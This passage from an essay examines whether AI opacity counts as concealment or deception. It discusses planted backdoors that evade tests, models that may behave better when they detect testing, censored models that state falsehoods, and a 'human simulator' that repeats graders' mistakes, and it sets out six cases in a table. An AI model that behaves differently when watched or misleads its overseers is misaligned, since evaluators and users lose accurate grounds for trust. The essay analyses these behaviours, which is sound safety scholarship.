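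The experience of Google DeepMind's interpretability team supports this. Its researchers work at the company that trains the Gemini models, but access alone has not been enough for ambitious reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's turn away from that work over the previous year and towards problems whose solutions would directly help make AI safe. The team might return to it if Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable.

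Access to a model's weights does not show that the model conceals nothing. A company can bury an awkward memo among a million documents and hand over all of them. But the company buries the memo on purpose, whereas nobody deliberately made the weights of most models hard to read. Cryptographers have shown that someone could plant a mechanism in a model that no efficient test will find, but then the person who planted it would be the one concealing it.

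Run transparency is the easiest of Creel's three kinds to improve. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, compares failures of language models with air crashes, which investigators can reconstruct using flight recorders. He finds no equivalent for language models and doubts that investigators can be sure which internal states caused a bad output. This is too pessimistic about records, because anyone with the weights and the exact text can regenerate the activations. Investigators may still be unable to interpret the activations, and they cannot regenerate them if the developer did not keep the text.

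### The comparison with human brains

People trust one another without examining each other's brains. The behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, point out that each person has around 100 billion neurons and no direct insight into them. People make up explanations for their own choices without meaning to mislead anyone. People deal with this by asking for reasons, raising objections and checking for consistency over time, and Chater and Myers propose treating AI systems the same way.

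The comparison with human brains is good evidence that opacity is not in itself concealment, since nobody accuses a witness of concealment just because her synapses can't be inspected. But she could still be hiding where she was last night. Similarly, a model that is opaque for ordinary reasons may also withhold particular facts, and we can't tell from the comparison whether it does.

Chater and Myers acknowledge that people have some basis for guessing how another person's explanation relates to her reasoning, because they share a cognitive architecture and an evolutionary history, but much less basis for guessing this about a language model. They also acknowledge that a system could pass every check for consistency and still be trying to deceive.

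In *Beyond transparency*, Durán defends a related view called computational reliabilism, which justifies trust in an algorithm by pointing to outside evidence that the algorithm is reliable. Many people instead justify that trust by showing how the algorithm's internal parts produce its outputs. Durán's approach is sensible for a program that performs the same way whether or not it is being tested. It is less helpful if a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, because its test results would then make it seem more reliable than it is elsewhere.

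The comparison also omits that researchers can change one activation in a model and run exactly the same text again, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California. Nobody can do that with a human brain. That brains go unexamined is therefore a poor excuse for leaving a model unexamined when an easy experiment would answer an important question.

### When the developer knows

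A developer that finds something in its model and keeps quiet is a separate and much simpler case. Its staff can know a fact and decide not to publish it, so the questions of what training favoured and whether deception requires intention don't arise. If they want to keep the public from finding out, they are concealing it. If they also want people to believe something false, and people do believe it, they meet the traditional definition of deception.

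*The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (Cofone, 2026) describes a company that had troubling information about its system and did not disclose it. A subsidiary of the US health insurer UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten patients who appealed a refusal of cover won, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. The patients who appealed may have had the strongest cases, so these figures don't show that nine-tenths of all refusals were wrong. But the company knew both figures, and either one would have been a reason to investigate.

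The company resisted disclosure for years, until a court ordered it to produce internal documents in March 2026. Nobody needed to understand the model's internals to see the problem. Cofone argues that complexity is a fair answer when someone asks why a model gave a particular output, but not when someone asks for its error rates.

He also examines the defence that people would game a system if they knew how it worked. This is a good defence only if people can easily change what the system measures without improving. An AI company could use it to justify keeping the questions in an honesty test secret, since a model trained on them might pass without becoming more honest. The defence is much weaker for keeping the results secret, because a company could publish how often a model showed unspoken signs of suspecting a test and still keep the questions private.

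Companies sometimes have good reasons to delay disclosure, such as an unfixed security flaw. The delay may then be justified, but it is still concealment. A company does not conceal what it has failed to look for, though it may be negligent if it avoids looking because it fears what it would find. Outsiders will struggle to tell such avoidance from an ordinary lack of time.

A developer can also mislead people by claiming to understand more than it does. In an essay published by Goodfire, Cammarata writes that "we can now understand most neurons" in models with up to trillions of parameters. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports two criticisms of the essay. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris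 Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch.

Hilton alleges exaggeration, which is different from deception. Cammarata labels his essay a working hypothesis, and the two men use very different standards for what counts as understanding. A reader, particularly one who sees only the headline, could still come away with a false belief. On the traditional account, a company would be deceiving a regulator if it said it understood its model while knowing that it did not.

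Some developers have openly admitted, in general terms, that they don't fully understand their models. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". After that statement, it is hard to accuse the company of hiding that its models are opaque. But a general admission doesn't disclose any specific finding, and a company could use it to help hide one.

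### Six cases

The table applies the premises to six cases, using the stronger version of premise 3. Premise 4 is a general claim about deception, so it appears only where a case depends on it.

| Case | Premise 1: would the information change a judgement? | Premise 2: is there a false belief? | Premise 3: did training favour the omission because it misled? | Which premise decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
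| Race in X-rays | Yes, if the network uses race | Only if someone assumes it can't detect race | No | 3 |
| Unexplained neurons | Unknown | Not about the neurons themselves | Unknown | 1 |
| The addition report | Yes, about whether to trust its explanations | Yes, for anyone who believes it | Probably not | 3 |
| Unspoken test awareness | Yes, if the awareness is real | Yes, if the awareness changes behaviour | Unknown | 3 |
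| Censored models | Yes | Yes, for anyone who believes them | Probably | 3 |
| The human simulator | Yes | Yes | Arguably, if people mislabelled some cases | 3 if the labels were all correct, otherwise 4 |

The X-ray networks do not conceal race. They output only predictions, so training could not have favoured silence about race over disclosure. A hospital could still be badly misled if it assumed that race played no part in a diagnosis, but that assumption would come from the hospital or the seller.

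The argument that unexplained neurons count as concealment fails at premise 1, at least for now, because nobody can say what information a particular unexplained neuron carries, let alone whether it would matter to an overseer. If researchers later find that one of these neurons detects when the model is being tested, they will need to judge that neuron separately, and the conclusion about the others will stay the same.

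The addition report is false, most likely because the model learned to imitate the way people explain sums. That imitation would score equally well whether or not a grader knew about the two paths. But if human raters had scored such explanations during training and preferred the familiar one because they believed it, training would have rewarded a false account for being convincing, and the report would come closer to deception by function.

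The censored models are the strongest of the six cases. They have important information but state the opposite, and the evidence suggests that training suppressed accurate answers. If the developers did this to keep users uninformed, premise 4 is unnecessary, because people intended the result and used the model to achieve it. The remaining doubt is about premise 3, since Casademunt and colleagues inferred the suppression from the models' behaviour, and a model that merely repeated official accounts from its training text would mislead users just as badly.

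The human simulator remains a disputed case even though every fact about it is stipulated. If all the training labels are correct, training does not favour the simulator for misleading anyone. If some are wrong, the simulator gains an advantage by repeating the mistakes. That advantage depends on the graders' ignorance, because graders who knew about the thefts would have labelled them correctly. But the graders were already wrong, and the simulator only agreed with them. Someone who counts keeping a person in error as misleading will accept premise 3 here, and the verdict then depends on whether deception requires intention.

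Unspoken test awareness is the most important of the disputed cases, because testers rely on a model's behaviour to decide whether it is safe to release. Researchers disagree about whether the signs in the activations reflect a suspicion of being tested or only register that the text looks artificial. Even if the suspicion is real, the model could have an innocent reason for not mentioning it. Training may favour getting on with the task over remarking on it, and a grader who knew about the suspicion would still prefer that. Or graders may have given higher marks to runs in which the model seemed to take the situation as real, in which case silence would have been rewarded because it kept them uninformed. The published studies of these signs don't show which of the two happened.
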